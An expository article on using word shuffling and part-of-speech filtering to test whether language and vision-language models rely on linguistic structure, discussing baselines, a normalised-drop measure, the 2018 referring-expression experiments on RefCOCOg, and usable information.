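# Word shuffling and part-of-speech filtering as tests of whether a model uses linguistic structure

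## What the tests ask and how they are run

Word shuffling and part-of-speech filtering test whether a language model, or any other system that takes text as input, uses linguistic structure, such as the word order that distinguishes "dog bites man" from "man bites dog". Shuffling puts the words of a text in random order, and filtering deletes every word outside certain grammatical categories. The experimenter then counts how many answers the system still gets right. A system that does nearly as well on the altered text seems not to need what was removed, but that conclusion depends on what the alteration actually removed and on how well the system would have done with no text at all.

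### Words, order and roles

A bag of words is a text reduced to the words it contains and how often each occurs. The two sentences about the dog and the man have the same bag. Linguistic structure is everything in a sentence beyond its bag of words: word order, how the words group into phrases, and the roles they play.

Syntax is the way words combine into phrases and sentences. *Schrödinger's Tree* (Kulmizev and Nivre, 2021), a survey of research on syntax in language models, distinguishes this abstract structure from the "coding properties" that mark it: word order, function words and inflection (changes in the form of a word). English distinguishes subject from object mainly by word order. Finnish uses case endings, so the Finnish words for "the dog chased the cat from the room" can appear in any order without changing who chased whom, although some orders sound odd. Shuffling therefore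 disrupts one coding property, and it disrupts syntax only to the extent that the language relies on word order. Even in English, some syntactic information can survive shuffling. In "chases the cats the dog", an example from the survey, the singular verb still indicates that the dog is doing the chasing.

A word's thematic role is the part it plays in what the sentence describes. The agent is the participant who acts, and the patient is the one who undergoes the action. These roles are different from grammatical positions. In *Do Large Language Models know who did what to whom?*, Denning, Guo and colleagues (2025) compare "the tiger punched the panther" with "the tiger was punched by the panther". The tiger is the subject of both sentences but the agent only in the first. Either animal could plausibly punch the other, so a reader needs the grammar to work out the roles. "The ball was kicked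 by the boy" is easier, because a reader who knows what balls and boys are can assign the roles from the bag of words. "Dog bites man" falls in between. A system given only the bag of words that always guessed the more common event would get that sentence right and "man bites dog" wrong, though the second seldom appears in ordinary text.

A part of speech is a grammatical category such as noun, verb or preposition. The textbook *Speech and Language Processing* (Jurafsky and Martin, 2026) defines these categories by how a word combines with its neighbours and which affixes it takes, more than by its meaning. Content words are nouns, verbs, adjectives and adverbs. Function words, such as "the", "of", "and" and "not", tend to be short and frequent, and often help structure the sentence. A part-of-speech filter keeps the words of chosen categories and deletes the rest. *What Context Features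 Can Transformer Language Models Use?* (O'Connor and Andreas, 2021) applies such filters to a news sentence about Pierre Vinken, 61, who is to join a company's board. Keeping only the nouns leaves "Pierre Vinken years board director Nov.", while keeping only function words and numbers leaves "61 the as a 29".

### Three questions behind one score

A model can give right answers while making little use of grammar. For example, a model judging whether a sentence from a film review is favourable could get "The film's performances are thrilling" right from the word "thrilling" alone, whatever the word order. *Out of Order* (Pham, Bui and colleagues, 2020) found that in SST-2, a standard set of such sentences, the polarity of a single prominent word predicts the label of the whole sentence at least 60% of the time. This shortcut arises because people who like a film use words of praise, and training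 rewards right answers however the model reaches them. A model that relied on the shortcut would fail on "not thrilling", but this would hardly lower its score if the test contained few such sentences.

An accuracy figure leaves several questions open, including whether the benchmark (the fixed set of test items) requires linguistic structure, which depends on the items and not on any model. For example, a system might have to choose between two bikes in a photograph, given the phrase "the blue bike behind the red car". If one bike is blue and the other green, the word "blue" is enough. If a blue bike stands behind a red car and a red bike stands behind a blue car, the bag of words fits both bikes, and only the grouping of "blue" with "bike" separates them. The phrase is equally grammatical in both cases, but the system needs its grammar only in the second.

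Whether a particular trained model relies on structure is a separate question. A model may depend on word order even for the easy photograph, where "blue" would have been enough, and then it will fail on shuffled phrases that it could in principle have answered. Or it may ignore word order for both photographs and get the hard one wrong. Finding structural information inside a model also doesn't show that the model relies on it. Denning and colleagues found components in four language models that tracked who did what to whom, but the models' overall representations of a sentence reflected its syntactic form much more than these roles.

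The direct way to check whether another model could do as well without the structure is to run the same test on a structure-blind baseline, a model that cannot represent the structure in question. If the baseline matches the ordinary model, the benchmark as scored does not require the structure. A lower score does not prove that the structure is required, because the words alone may determine the answer even if no available model can work it out. O'Connor and Andreas give the extreme case of a text that contains a password in hashed (one-way encoded) form. In principle the hash narrows the password to a few candidates, but no known efficient method can recover it.

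Feng, Wallace and Boyd-Graber (2019), in *Misleading Failures of Partial-input Baselines*, describe the same asymmetry for models that see only part of each item, such as the question without the image. A high score shows that the dataset can be solved in an unintended way, but a low score shows only that this model found no usable pattern in the part it saw. They demonstrated this by altering a dataset of sentence pairs so that the first sentence was the name of the correct answer. A model that saw only the second sentence could do no better than chance, even though anyone could solve the dataset by reading one word. A high score shows that a cue exists but, as *Auditing Failure Attribution* (2026) notes, it does not show that models with the full input use that cue.

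These questions are easy to confuse. Kulmizev and Nivre point to two groups who found that models' answers hardly changed when the words were out of order, but who drew different conclusions. Pham and colleagues concluded that GLUE, a collection of English comprehension tasks, does not necessarily require syntax. Sinha and colleagues, working on one kind of task, concluded that the models do not yet know syntax as people do. Both conclusions may be right, but an unchanged score alone cannot establish either.

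A model's design does not show whether it uses linguistic structure. A system with separate parts for an object, its neighbour and the relation between them may still learn to answer from the nouns alone if they suffice. *Visual Referring Expression Recognition* (Cirik, Morency and Berg-Kirkpatrick, 2018) tested such systems for this reason. Conversely, recurrent networks, which read a sentence word by word and have no built-in grammar, have learned to make a verb agree with its subject across intervening nouns, as in "the keys to the cabinet are on the table".

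### The procedure

The experimenter first states which structure the corruption should destroy, since no single corruption removes all linguistic structure. A shuffle is meant to destroy word order, which is the main way English marks roles. A filter that keeps only nouns and adjectives is meant to remove the relations that verbs and prepositions express.

The next step is to check that the corruption does what it is stated to do. Experimenters often skip this check, which makes a small drop in score hard to interpret. *Word Order and World Knowledge* (2024) lists the competing explanations for scores that barely change: the tasks may not require word order, the models may not rely on it, or the shuffle may have left the essential order in place. The last is a particular risk with short texts. Three words have six possible orders, so a random shuffle of "dog bites man" returns the original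 one time in six. Pham and colleagues redrew each shuffle until it differed from the original, which removes exact copies but not near copies.

Filters also need checking. Keeping only the nouns turns the two opening sentences into "dog man" and "man dog", which still differ and keep the nouns in their original order. Keeping the content words of "the man was bitten by the dog" gives "man bitten dog", which wrongly suggests that the man did the biting. The filter also depends on a tagger, a program that assigns parts of speech. Taggers label about 97% of English words correctly, according to Jurafsky and Martin, which is about as well as people do. If the errors were independent, a tagger with that accuracy would mislabel at least one word in about a quarter of ten-word phrases.

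The experimenter then corrupts the text and leaves everything else unchanged, including the image, the answer options and any second text. Pham and colleagues, for instance, reordered one sentence in each pair and left the other intact. They also averaged their results over ten random shuffles, because some shuffles may be easier for the model than others. The experimenter also has to decide whether to corrupt the text only in the test or in training as well, which changes what the result means.

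The score on corrupted text is hard to interpret without other scores on the same items. The upper reference point is the score with the full text, and the lower one is the score when the model receives everything except the text under study. Benchmarks that combine images and text now often include such conditions. *Are Multimodal Benchmarks Really Useful?* (2026) tests each model with the image and question, the image alone, the question alone, and neither, always keeping the answer options. *Jako Tako or Fluent?* (2026), which presents a Polish benchmark, hides the question and keeps the image; for yes/no items, the model is told only to answer yes or no.

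Chance is a third reference point, but it can't replace the no-text score. A model's score without part of the input may be close to chance or far above it. In *SuperMemory-VQA* (2026), a benchmark of questions about video, a language model that saw the questions and options without the video scored 23.8%, while guessing among four options gives 25%. *Benchmark Designers Should "Train on the Test Set"* (2025) reports that GPT-4o scored 52.3% on the multiple-choice questions in MMMU, a benchmark of questions about images, without seeing the images. Both examples remove visual input, but the remaining input may also reveal much of the answer when text is removed.

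The chance baseline is sometimes higher than uniform guessing would give. If "no" is correct for 70% of the items in a yes/no test, a model that always answers "no" scores 70%. Jurafsky and Martin advise comparing any classifier with at least this kind of baseline. In tagging, the equivalent is to give each word its most frequent label. That is already about 92% accurate, so the 97% above is only about five percentage points better.

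### The normalised drop

The plain difference between the full and corrupted scores ignores how much the text was worth to begin with. The normalised drop corrects for this. It divides the loss of accuracy under corruption by the accuracy that the full text adds over no text:

normalised drop = (A_full − A_corrupted) / (A_full − A_no text)

A_full is the accuracy with the full text, A_corrupted is the accuracy with the damaged text, and A_no text is the accuracy with no text. Two invented benchmarks show the difference this makes.

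| | Full text | Shuffled text | No text | Drop in points | Normalised drop |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Benchmark A | 90% | 85% | 40% | 5 | 5/50 = 0.10 |
| Benchmark B | 90% | 85% | 80% | 5 | 5/10 = 0.50 |

Having the text adds 50 points on A, and shuffling removes a tenth of that gain, while on B the text adds only 10 points and shuffling removes half. The results would look identical from the first two columns alone. Using chance instead of the no-text score as the baseline would also hide the difference. If both tests had four answer options, the fraction lost would be 5/65, or about 0.08, for each.

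Published measures use slightly different forms of this idea. The Word-Order Sensitivity score of Pham and colleagues is (100 − p)/(100 − b), where p is the accuracy after shuffling and b is chance accuracy. The accuracy before shuffling is 100% because they kept only items that the model had answered correctly. With two equally common answers, b is 50, so a shuffled accuracy of 75% gives a score of 0.5. O'Connor and Andreas use a measure closer to the formula above, with a trained no-information model as the floor, but they measure how well a model predicts the next word instead of counting right answers.

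A normalised drop of 0 means that the corruption did not change the model's score, and 1 means that the model scored the same with the damaged text as with no text. The value can exceed 1, when the model does worse with the damaged text than with none, or fall below 0, when it does better with the damaged text than with the original. The floor, which is the no-text score, should come from the same procedure as the corrupted score, so if the experimenter trains a fresh model on shuffled text, the no-text score should also come from a fresh model.

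The ratio becomes unreliable when the text adds little to accuracy. If a model scores 62% with the full text and 60% without it, a loss of one point gives a normalised drop of 0.5. But with 1,000 test items, an accuracy near 60% has a standard error of about 1.5 points, so both the one-point loss and the two-point gap it is divided by may be noise. In such cases it is better to report the separate accuracies without the ratio.

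## The 2018 experiments on referring expressions

Cirik and colleagues applied shuffling and filtering to referring expression recognition, the task of finding the object in a photograph that a phrase such as "the woman holding a grey umbrella" describes. They tested two systems designed to represent relations between objects. Neither lost much accuracy when its text was shuffled or when the verbs and prepositions were removed, and one of them found the right object twice as often as chance without any text. The researchers concluded that the systems do not depend strongly on syntax. Their experiments support the narrower claim that systems of this design can reach almost the same accuracy on this dataset without word order.

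The dataset was Google-Ref, which later papers call RefCOCOg. Mao, Huang and colleagues built it for *Generation and Comprehension of Unambiguous Object Descriptions* (2015) from COCO, a large collection of photographs with outlines and category labels for common objects. They paid online workers to describe one highlighted object, and other workers then tried to click on that object using only the description. If the click missed, someone else wrote a new description. The process produced 104,560 expressions, averaging 8.4 words, for 54,822 objects.

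Cirik and colleagues gave the systems a box around every labelled object, so a system only had to choose one of the boxes. The test set contains 9,602 expressions about photographs that are not in the training set. In *Words aren't enough, their order matters*, Akula, Gella and colleagues (2020) counted an average of 8.2 boxes per test photograph.

### How the two systems work

*Modeling Relationships in Referential Expressions with Compositional Modular Networks* (Hu, Rohrbach and colleagues, 2016) introduced Compositional Modular Networks (CMN), designed to divide each expression into a subject, a relation and an object. In the umbrella example, the subject is "the woman", the relation "holding" and the object "a grey umbrella". The woman is the target, and the umbrella is a supporting object, which the speaker mentions only to help identify her.

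An LSTM, a type of recurrent network, reads the expression in both directions and gives every word three weights, one each for the subject, the relation and the object, so a word can belong partly to more than one part. CMN then represents each part as a weighted average of word vectors (lists of numbers that stand for words). If training goes as intended, "woman" gets most of the weight in the subject average and "umbrella" gets most of it in the object average.

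Two modules compare these averages with the photograph. The localisation module scores how well a single box matches the subject or the object, using the box's appearance, position and size. The relationship module scores how well a pair of boxes matches the relation, using positions and sizes alone. CMN adds up the scores for each pair:

pair score = subject match (target box) + object match (supporting box) + relation match (both boxes)

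CMN gives each candidate target the score of its best pair and chooses the candidate with the highest score. Google-Ref labels only the targets, so the training data doesn't show which box is the umbrella or which words express the relation.

Word order affects CMN only through the weights, because an average doesn't depend on the order of its terms. Mao and colleagues compare "a dark horse carrying a woman", which describes the horse, with "a woman on the dark horse", which describes the woman. They expected methods that average word vectors to fail on such pairs. CMN can in principle get both right by giving the first noun most of the subject weight. Shuffling the text removes that cue, so CMN can use only which words are present.

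Nagaraja, Morariu and Davis (2016), in *Modeling Context Between Objects for Referring Expression Understanding*, designed the other system, CNN+LSTM-MIL, which does not divide the expression at all. It takes a candidate target and a context region, which may be another object or the whole photograph, and estimates how probable the expression is as a description of that target. A convolutional neural network (the CNN) supplies visual features of both regions. An LSTM then predicts the expression one word at a time, from these features and the words so far. The system combines the estimates from the different context regions:

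p(expression | target) = 1 − (1 − p₁)(1 − p₂)(1 − p₃)…

Here p₁ is the probability of the expression with the first context region, p₂ with the second, and so on. For two context regions with probabilities of .5 and .4, the result is 1 − .5 × .6 = .7. The system chooses the target with the highest result.

MIL stands for multiple-instance learning, a way of training when labels apply to groups of examples rather than single examples. Here, a group consists of all the pairs that contain the correct target. Training makes the expression more probable for this group than for pairs with a wrong target, so the system needs no labels for supporting objects.

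Both design papers already contained signs that relations add little to accuracy on Google-Ref. Hu and colleagues scored 69.3% with the full CMN and 66.5% with the localisation module alone, which considers one box at a time. Nagaraja and colleagues scored 68.4% with other objects as context. With only the whole photograph as context, they scored 67.9% or 65.9%, depending on the training objective.

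CMN can make much more use of relations when the data require it. Hu and colleagues also tested it on artificial images of coloured shapes, with expressions such as "the green square right of a red circle". Several shapes in each image fitted the subject, so the relation was needed to identify the right one. The full model scored 99.99%, and the localisation module alone scored 46.27%. The relational part of CMN therefore added more than fifty points here, compared with less than three on Google-Ref.

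### Results with shuffled and filtered expressions

Cirik and colleagues stated a premise for each of their three experiments:

1. Shuffling the words of an English expression obscures its syntactic structure.
2. Keeping only nouns and adjectives obscures the relations between objects, which verbs and prepositions usually express.
3. Without the expression, a system has too little information to solve the task, so high accuracy would indicate a bias in the dataset.

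They trained a new system from scratch for every condition, and damaged the training and test expressions in the same way.

| Text in training and testing | CMN | Drop | CNN+LSTM-MIL | Drop | Normalised drop, CMN |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full expression | .705 | – | .684 | – | 0 |
| Shuffled | .675 | .030 | .630 | .054 | 0.10 |
| Nouns and adjectives | .687 | .018 | .644 | .040 | 0.06 |
| Nouns only | .642 | .063 | .597 | .087 | 0.21 |
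| Adjectives only | .585 | .120 | .533 | .151 | 0.41 |
| No expression | .411 | .294 | not tested | – | 1 |

The normalised drops are calculated from the scores in the CMN column. The full expression raises accuracy from .411 to .705, a gain of .294. Shuffling removes .030 of that gain, so the normalised drop is .030/.294, or about 0.10. If the floor were random choice of a box (.204), the normalised drop would be .030/.501, or 0.06.

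The same calculation is not possible for CNN+LSTM-MIL because Cirik and colleagues did not train it without text. If its floor were also .411, its normalised drop would be about 0.20 for shuffling and 0.15 for keeping only nouns and adjectives, making it roughly twice as sensitive as CMN. One possible reason is that it predicts each word from the words before it. This is much harder when the order is random, even if the order carries no information about which object is the target.

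The scores for single word classes show that the words in an expression often convey overlapping information. CMN keeps 79% of the gain from the full expression with nouns only, and 59% with adjectives only. These add up to 138%, so nouns and adjectives must often identify the same object independently. For one photograph in Google-Ref, a worker wrote "a girl wearing glasses and a pink shirt". If the other girls in the picture wear neither, either "glasses" or "pink" is enough to identify her. This redundancy helps to explain why removing the verbs and prepositions lowers the score so little.

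The filter also removes less than the authors assume. Nagaraja and colleagues give "a white truck in front of a yellow truck" as a typical expression from the dataset. Keeping only its nouns and adjectives leaves "white truck front yellow truck". The noun "front" still conveys the relation, and the word order shows which truck is the target and which colour belongs to it. Spatial words such as "left", "right", "side" and "middle" also survive the filter in many phrases. A small drop is therefore weak evidence that relations do not matter.

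Shuffling the same expression might give "truck a yellow of front white in truck a", which keeps every word but no longer shows which truck is in front. Both systems scored lower with shuffled text than with only nouns and adjectives in their original order, by .012 for CMN and .014 for CNN+LSTM-MIL. At face value, losing word order hurt these systems slightly more than losing all the verbs, prepositions and other discarded words, which counts against the view that they make no use of order. Cirik and colleagues did not test shuffled nouns and adjectives, which would have removed both the word order and the other words.

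Differences this small may partly reflect chance. With 9,602 test expressions, an accuracy near .70 has a standard error of about .005, so sampling alone is unlikely to explain a drop of .030. Variation between training runs is harder to assess because Cirik and colleagues report only one score per condition, but other published scores for CMN on unaltered Google-Ref text give some idea of it. Hu and colleagues reported .693, Akula and colleagues reported .694, and *Using Syntax to Ground Referring Expressions in Natural Images* (Cirik, Berg-Kirkpatrick and Morency, 2018) reported .697, all lower than the .705 in the table. If the true score for the full expression were .694, the drop would shrink from .018 to .007 for nouns and adjectives and from .030 to .019 for shuffling.

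### How the photographs gave the targets away

CMN without any text chose the right box for 41.1% of the expressions, about twice the 20.4% for random choice. (Random choice does better than one in 8.2 because photographs with only a few boxes raise the average.) CMN beat random choice mainly because of how Mao and colleagues selected the objects for workers to describe. They included an object only if its photograph contained between two and four objects of the same type and its box covered at least 5% of the image.

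The rule about numbers was meant to produce more specific expressions. In an earlier dataset, ReferIt, many photographs had only one object of the type in question, so "the dog" could be a complete description. If there had to be at least two dogs, the workers had to write something more specific. But the systems in the 2018 experiments chose among all the labelled objects, including those that could never be targets. In a photograph of three people on a beach with one dog, one bench and three distant birds, a random guess among the eight boxes is right one time in eight. The dog and the bench are the only ones of their type and the birds are too small, so only the three people could be targets. Anyone who knew the selection rules could guess correctly one time in three without reading the expression.

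A system can benefit from the rules without being given them, by learning from the training set that people are often targets and small boxes never are. Cirik and colleagues found that 43 of 90 COCO categories were targets less than 1% of the time they occurred in images. They attribute the image-only score to the rule about numbers and do not mention the rule about size, although their systems receive each box's size as an input and could easily exploit that rule.

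This result also contradicts an assumption in the design of CNN+LSTM-MIL. Nagaraja and colleagues adopted Mao and colleagues' simplification that every region is equally likely to be the target before anyone reads the expression. Mao and colleagues wrote that this was approximately true because of how they had built the dataset. It may be roughly true of the objects that met their criteria, but it is far from true of all the boxes in a photograph.

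To find out how well a model could do with simple cues, Cirik and colleagues built a pipeline of two small networks, which they called Neural Sieves. Sieve I does not receive the expression. It scores each box with a weighted sum of the box's visual features, position and size, then turns the scores into probabilities. Because it scores each box separately, it cannot directly count the suitcases in a photograph, but it can learn that suitcases are targets more often than benches are. Sieve II takes the expression as input and predicts whether each remaining box has the same category as the target, without distinguishing between objects of the same category, such as two suitcases.

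The next table gives the share of expressions for which the target was among a system's first one, two or three choices.

| | First choice | First two | First three |
|---|---|---|---|
| CMN | .705 | .926 | .979 |
| CNN+LSTM-MIL | .684 | .907 | .972 |
| Sieves I and II | .488 | .842 | .953 |
| CMN without text | .411 | .731 | .885 |
| Sieve I | .401 | .712 | .866 |
| Random choice | .204 | .403 | .557 |

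Cirik and colleagues emphasise that the two sieves together place the target in the first two choices 84.2% of the time, which they say may explain the high scores of more complex systems. They also find it surprising that CMN without text scores higher with two choices (.731) than the full CMN does with one (.705). But a second choice raises any system's score, and it almost doubles the score of random guessing.

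The selection rules make the figure of 84.2% less impressive than it sounds. Every target has between one and three other objects of its type in the photograph. A system that identifies the category correctly but picks at random within it will have the target among its first two choices every time if there is one other object, two-thirds of the time if there are two, and half the time if there are three. *Ref-Adv* (Dong, Yang and colleagues, 2026) reports an average of 1.64 other objects of the same category in RefCOCOg, so identifying the category alone should produce a high score when two choices are allowed.

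The scores for the first choice are more informative. Adding the category raises accuracy from .401 to .488, while CMN reaches .705 with the full expression. The category therefore accounts for less than a third of the improvement, and the rest must come from words that distinguish objects of the same type. CMN scored .642 when given only the nouns, far above the sieves, so the nouns contribute much more than the target's category. They also name clothing, supporting objects and positions. The sieves explain why the target is easy to narrow down, but not how CMN makes the final choice.

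Newer systems can still find many of the targets from the photographs alone. When Dong and colleagues replaced every expression in RefCOCOg with "the one", two multimodal models still found about 38% of the targets, even though they had to draw the boxes themselves.

### Whether the systems depend on syntax

Cirik and colleagues concluded from the small drop after shuffling that the models "do not strongly depend on the syntactic structure" of the expression and may exploit shallower correlations. But the scores of .705 and .675 come from two separate CMNs, one trained and tested only on normal expressions and the other only on shuffled ones. The comparison shows how much accuracy the CMN design loses when word order is never available, but not whether or how the CMN trained on normal expressions uses word order.

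Suppose that the CMN trained on normal text always gives the first noun most of the subject weight. It then relies on word order for every expression, and shuffling its test expressions would often make it treat the umbrella, not the woman, as the subject. A new CMN trained on shuffled text cannot use this strategy, but it can learn that "woman" names a target more often than "umbrella" does, so it may do almost as well as the original. The published scores are equally consistent with this case and with one in which the original CMN used order only for the few expressions that need it.

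Cirik and colleagues asked whether systems designed to incorporate linguistic structure "actually require it and make use of it". Training on shuffled text helps answer whether they require it. A system that had only ever received shuffled text scored .675 on Google-Ref, so that much accuracy is possible without word order. Finding out whether the original systems use word order takes other tests, such as shuffling the text only at test time. Akula and colleagues cite the 2018 result as evidence that models rely on biases in the data more than on word order, but they don't mention that the models had been retrained. When Dong and colleagues scrambled RefCOCOg expressions only at test time, their two newer models lost about 14 points. These models differ too much from CMN for a direct comparison, but the size of the drop shows why it matters whether a model was retrained on shuffled text or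 only tested on it.

The size of the drops also depends on hyperparameters, the settings such as layer size and learning rate that an experimenter fixes before training. For the damaged text, Cirik and colleagues reused the settings of the best published version of each system and did not search for better ones. Those settings suited normal text, so a search might have raised the scores on damaged text and made the drops smaller. This possibility strengthens the case that a system can do well without word order. It does not support the claim about the systems trained on normal text, because better settings for a new system would not change how the old one works.

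The score of .675 is also limited evidence about the dataset. CMN chose the wrong box for 29.5% of the expressions even with the full text. Many of these may need grammar, but an expression that CMN gets wrong with or without word order does not contribute to the drop. Akula and colleagues later scored 83.6% on the same test set with a newer system, ViLBERT. The 2018 experiments cannot show whether a system could reach that level without word order, though people identified 83.7% of the targets from shuffled expressions in a study by Akula and colleagues.

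The companion paper on using syntax, which introduced a system called GroundNet, gives better evidence about the systems trained on normal text. Cirik and colleagues had an annotator mark the supporting objects for 2,400 Google-Ref expressions. In 1,377 of them (57%), there was no supporting object to mark, so these expressions did not call for a relation between two labelled objects. For the other 1,023, they checked whether each system chose a correct supporting object. All the systems were trained and tested on normal text. CMN chose correctly 11.1% of the time, about what guessing among nine boxes would give, and CNN+LSTM-MIL did so 15.0% of the time.

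GroundNet, which uses a parser to divide the expression into phrases, found a correct supporting object 60.6% of the time, but it identified only 65.7% of targets, compared with 69.7% for CMN. When its modules could use the whole expression, not just the parser's phrases, its accuracy on targets rose to 68.9% and its accuracy on supporting objects fell to 10.6%. On this dataset, then, finding the supporting object did not help a system find the target.

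These results show that CMN's parts did not work as their designers intended. CMN could choose the right woman even when the box it chose as the supporting object had nothing to do with the umbrella. This supports the suspicion that the trained systems made little use of relations between objects. They may still have used word order for something simpler, such as working out that the phrase describes a woman and not an umbrella.

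## Corrupting the test text only, or the training text as well

In test-time corruption, a model trained on normal text is tested on shuffled text. This tests the model of interest, but its score may fall partly because the input is unlike its training text, and not only because shuffling removed information. In train-and-test corruption, the experimenter trains a new model on shuffled text and tests it on text shuffled in the same way, as Cirik and colleagues did in 2018. The test input then resembles the training text, but the score measures the new model's performance, not the original's.

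### What unfamiliar input can do to a score

The effect is easiest to see with images. In *A Benchmark for Interpretability Methods in Deep Neural Networks*, Hooker, Erhan and colleagues (2018) trained a classifier on ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs, and it classified 76.68% of the test photographs correctly. When they replaced a random 90% of the pixels in each test photograph with the average colour, the same classifier got 0.5% right. New classifiers trained on photographs with this damage got 63.53% right. The remaining pixels therefore held enough information to classify most of the photographs correctly, but the original classifier had not been trained on such images and could not use it.

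A language model trained only on ordinary sentences may fail on "umbrella the grey woman a holding" because it needs the word order to work out who is holding what, or because any string so unlike its training text would disrupt its predictions.

Chen, Liao and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking Dense Sequential Chains*, report a case in which lost information cannot fully explain the drop in score. They had language models write out their reasoning on a problem, altered that reasoning, and made the same model answer immediately from the altered version. On programming problems, the open model OLMo-3.1-32B solved 55.9% with its reasoning intact, 7.6% with no reasoning and 0.25% with the words of its reasoning shuffled. Shuffled reasoning holds at least as much information as none, so something other than missing information must have pushed the score below 7.6%. The normalised drop, which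 divides the loss from shuffling by the loss from removing the reasoning, is 55.66/48.27, or 1.15. When they replaced each word with one drawn at random from the same reasoning, which leaves much the same vocabulary, the model solved 14.8%. On competition mathematics, where the answer is a single number that the reasoning usually contains, shuffling hardly changed the model's score (78.0% to 77.7%).

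### What each design can establish

The drops from the two designs are related. Suppose that a normally trained model ignored word order completely. It would score the same on shuffled text, and so would a fresh model that arrived at the same weights by training on shuffled text. More generally, the normally trained model is always one candidate for the best model on shuffled text. If training always found the best candidate, the train-and-test drop could never be larger than the test-time drop, which would then have two parts:

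test-time drop = train-and-test drop + the part that retraining recovers

For the damaged photographs, this gives 76.2 = 13.2 + 63.0 percentage points.

When both the training and test text are corrupted, the drop in score reflects the loss of information that models of this kind cannot replace from what is left. A normally trained model that scores higher on intact text must be using that information, because otherwise it would score just as well on the corrupted text without retraining.

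When retraining on corrupted text recovers some of the lost performance, that part of the loss may have come from unfamiliar input. It may also have come from real reliance on a cue that another cue can replace. For example, a CMN might normally rely on the first noun but, when trained on shuffled text, learn which nouns tend to name targets. Retraining therefore removes both the effect of unfamiliar input and this kind of reliance from the measurement.

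| Corrupted text | Drop | Permitted conclusion | Still open |
|---|---|---|---|
| Test only | Small | This trained model relies little on the structure for these items | Whether it would use the structure where an item requires it |
| Test only | Large | This model's answers depend on intact text | How much of the drop comes from lost information and how much from unfamiliar input |
| Training and test | Small | A model of this kind can score nearly as well without the structure, so the benchmark does not require it for scores at that level | Whether a normally trained model relies on it |
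| Training and test | Large | Models of this kind could not make up for the loss; if training went well, the normally trained model uses the structure | Whether a better model could do without it |

Each row applies only if the corruption removed the structure in question. The two small drops are also easy to confuse. *NLI Data Sanity Check* (2021), which deleted whole word classes from sentence pairs, proposes that high scores after training on such text would show that models use clues in the data instead of reasoning. This inference applies only to models trained on the corrupted text.

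### Usable information

Train-and-test corruption has a theoretical basis in usable information, or V-information. *A Theory of Usable Information Under Computational Constraints* (Xu, Zhao and colleagues, 2020) addresses a gap in ordinary information theory, which measures how much a message would reduce the uncertainty of a reader with unlimited computing power. Encrypted messages are highly informative by that measure, because such a reader could decrypt them. The paper replaces the unlimited reader with a family of models, V, such as all networks of a certain architecture.

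The calculation uses the log loss, which is minus the logarithm of the probability that a model gave to the right answer. With natural logarithms, a probability of one in twenty gives a loss of about 3.00. Usable information is then the difference between two averages:

usable information = lowest loss without the context − lowest loss with the context

"Lowest" refers to the best model in the family, and the best model without the context usually differs from the best model with it. In practice, an experimenter trains one model with the context and one without it, then compares their losses on new text.

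O'Connor and Andreas's hashed password example shows why the choice of family matters. If the family contained every possible function, the hash would lower the loss greatly. For a family of practical language models, the lowest loss is the same with or without the hash, so the usable information is zero. Replacing the hash with the password would sharply raise the usable information for these models, although it would barely lower the loss any further for the family of all functions.

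Usable information is never negative if the model family includes models that ignore the context. But unlike ordinary information, it can increase when the text is processed, for example by decrypting it. *Understanding Dataset Difficulty with V-Usable Information* (Ethayarajh, Choi and Swayamdipta, 2021) therefore warns against treating the score on intact text as an upper limit. An alteration might make the useful part easier for a model to find.

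They applied the measure to SNLI, a set of sentence pairs in which the second sentence follows from the first, contradicts it or does neither. When the second sentence followed from the first, the intact text gave the language model BERT an average of 1.19 bits of usable information about the answer, and shuffled text gave 1.13 bits. Shuffling removed between 5% and 8% of the usable information, depending on the kind of pair. They fine-tuned a separate copy of BERT for each condition, and each copy had already learned from ordinary text before this further training. The result shows that BERT can learn this task almost as well from unordered words, but it doesn't show that a model that had never seen ordered text could do the same.

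Percentages of usable information can't be read as percentages of accuracy. Usable information is measured with log loss, which depends on how much probability a model gives the right answer, not just whether it picks that answer. Ethayarajh and colleagues saw usable information decline in long training runs while accuracy barely changed.

The speed of learning can matter as well. *Rissanen Data Analysis* (2021) trains models on growing portions of a dataset and adds up their loss when predicting the answers in the next portion. If a model trained on shuffled text reaches the same final accuracy but needs more examples, the total is higher. By this measure, word order was useful on every language task in the study.

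### Order and word class in long contexts

O'Connor and Andreas used usable information to find out what language models gain from text several hundred words back. They calculated a ratio, ablated information, which has the same form as the normalised drop but uses losses in place of accuracies:

ablated information = (loss with corrupted context − loss with intact context) / (loss without the context − loss with intact context)

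As an invented example, suppose models trained separately for each condition have a loss of 3.20 without the extra context, 3.00 with it and 3.04 with a corrupted version. The context lowers the loss by 0.20 and corrupting it raises the loss by 0.04, so the corruption has removed 0.04/0.20, or 20%, of the usable information.

The main experiments used models with the architecture of GPT-2, trained from random starting weights on WikiText-103, about 103 million words of Wikipedia articles. Apart from two reference models, each model received 512 tokens (words or pieces of words) of damaged text, then predicted each next token in up to 512 tokens of intact text. One reference model received the earlier 512 tokens undamaged, and the other did not receive them. The results are averages over two training runs.

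The mid-range condition covers predictions of the first 256 intact tokens, and the long-range condition covers the next 256. Even in the mid-range condition, a model predicting the 200th intact token has 199 intact tokens immediately before it. The experiments therefore measure the value of order in more distant text, not whether a model needs grammar to complete the current sentence.

| Change to the earlier 512 tokens | Usable information removed, mid-range | Long-range |
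|---|---|---|
| Shuffle all words | 41% | 84% |
| Shuffle groups of three words across the whole passage | 31% | 50% |
| Shuffle the words within each group of three | 14% | 41% |
| Shuffle groups of three within each sentence | 16% | 35% |
| Shuffle whole sentences | 17% | 14% |
| Replace the passage with the 512 tokens before it | 55% | 69% |
| Keep only names and quantities | 39% | 31% |

Shuffling words within groups of three can turn "man bites dog" into "dog bites man", yet it removed only 14% of the usable information in the mid-range condition. The words of a later paragraph may seldom depend on who did what to whom, or models of this size may be unable to use that information. The measure cannot distinguish these explanations, because the usable information about who did what to whom is zero in both cases.

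Order mattered at long range, more than the phrase "bag of words" implies. Shuffling all the words of the correct passage removed 84%, more than replacing the passage with intact text from earlier in the article. The order of whole sentences mattered least, so most of the value of order seems to come from which words are close together.

However, the percentages are shares of different totals. Going from 256 to 768 tokens of context lowered perplexity, the exponential of the average loss, by about 4%. This is a reduction of only about 0.04 in the average loss, a fifth of the gain in the invented example, and 84% of it is about 0.03. In the mid-range condition, the models have less intact text to use, so the earlier passage should help them more, and the 41% lost there may well be the larger amount in absolute terms.

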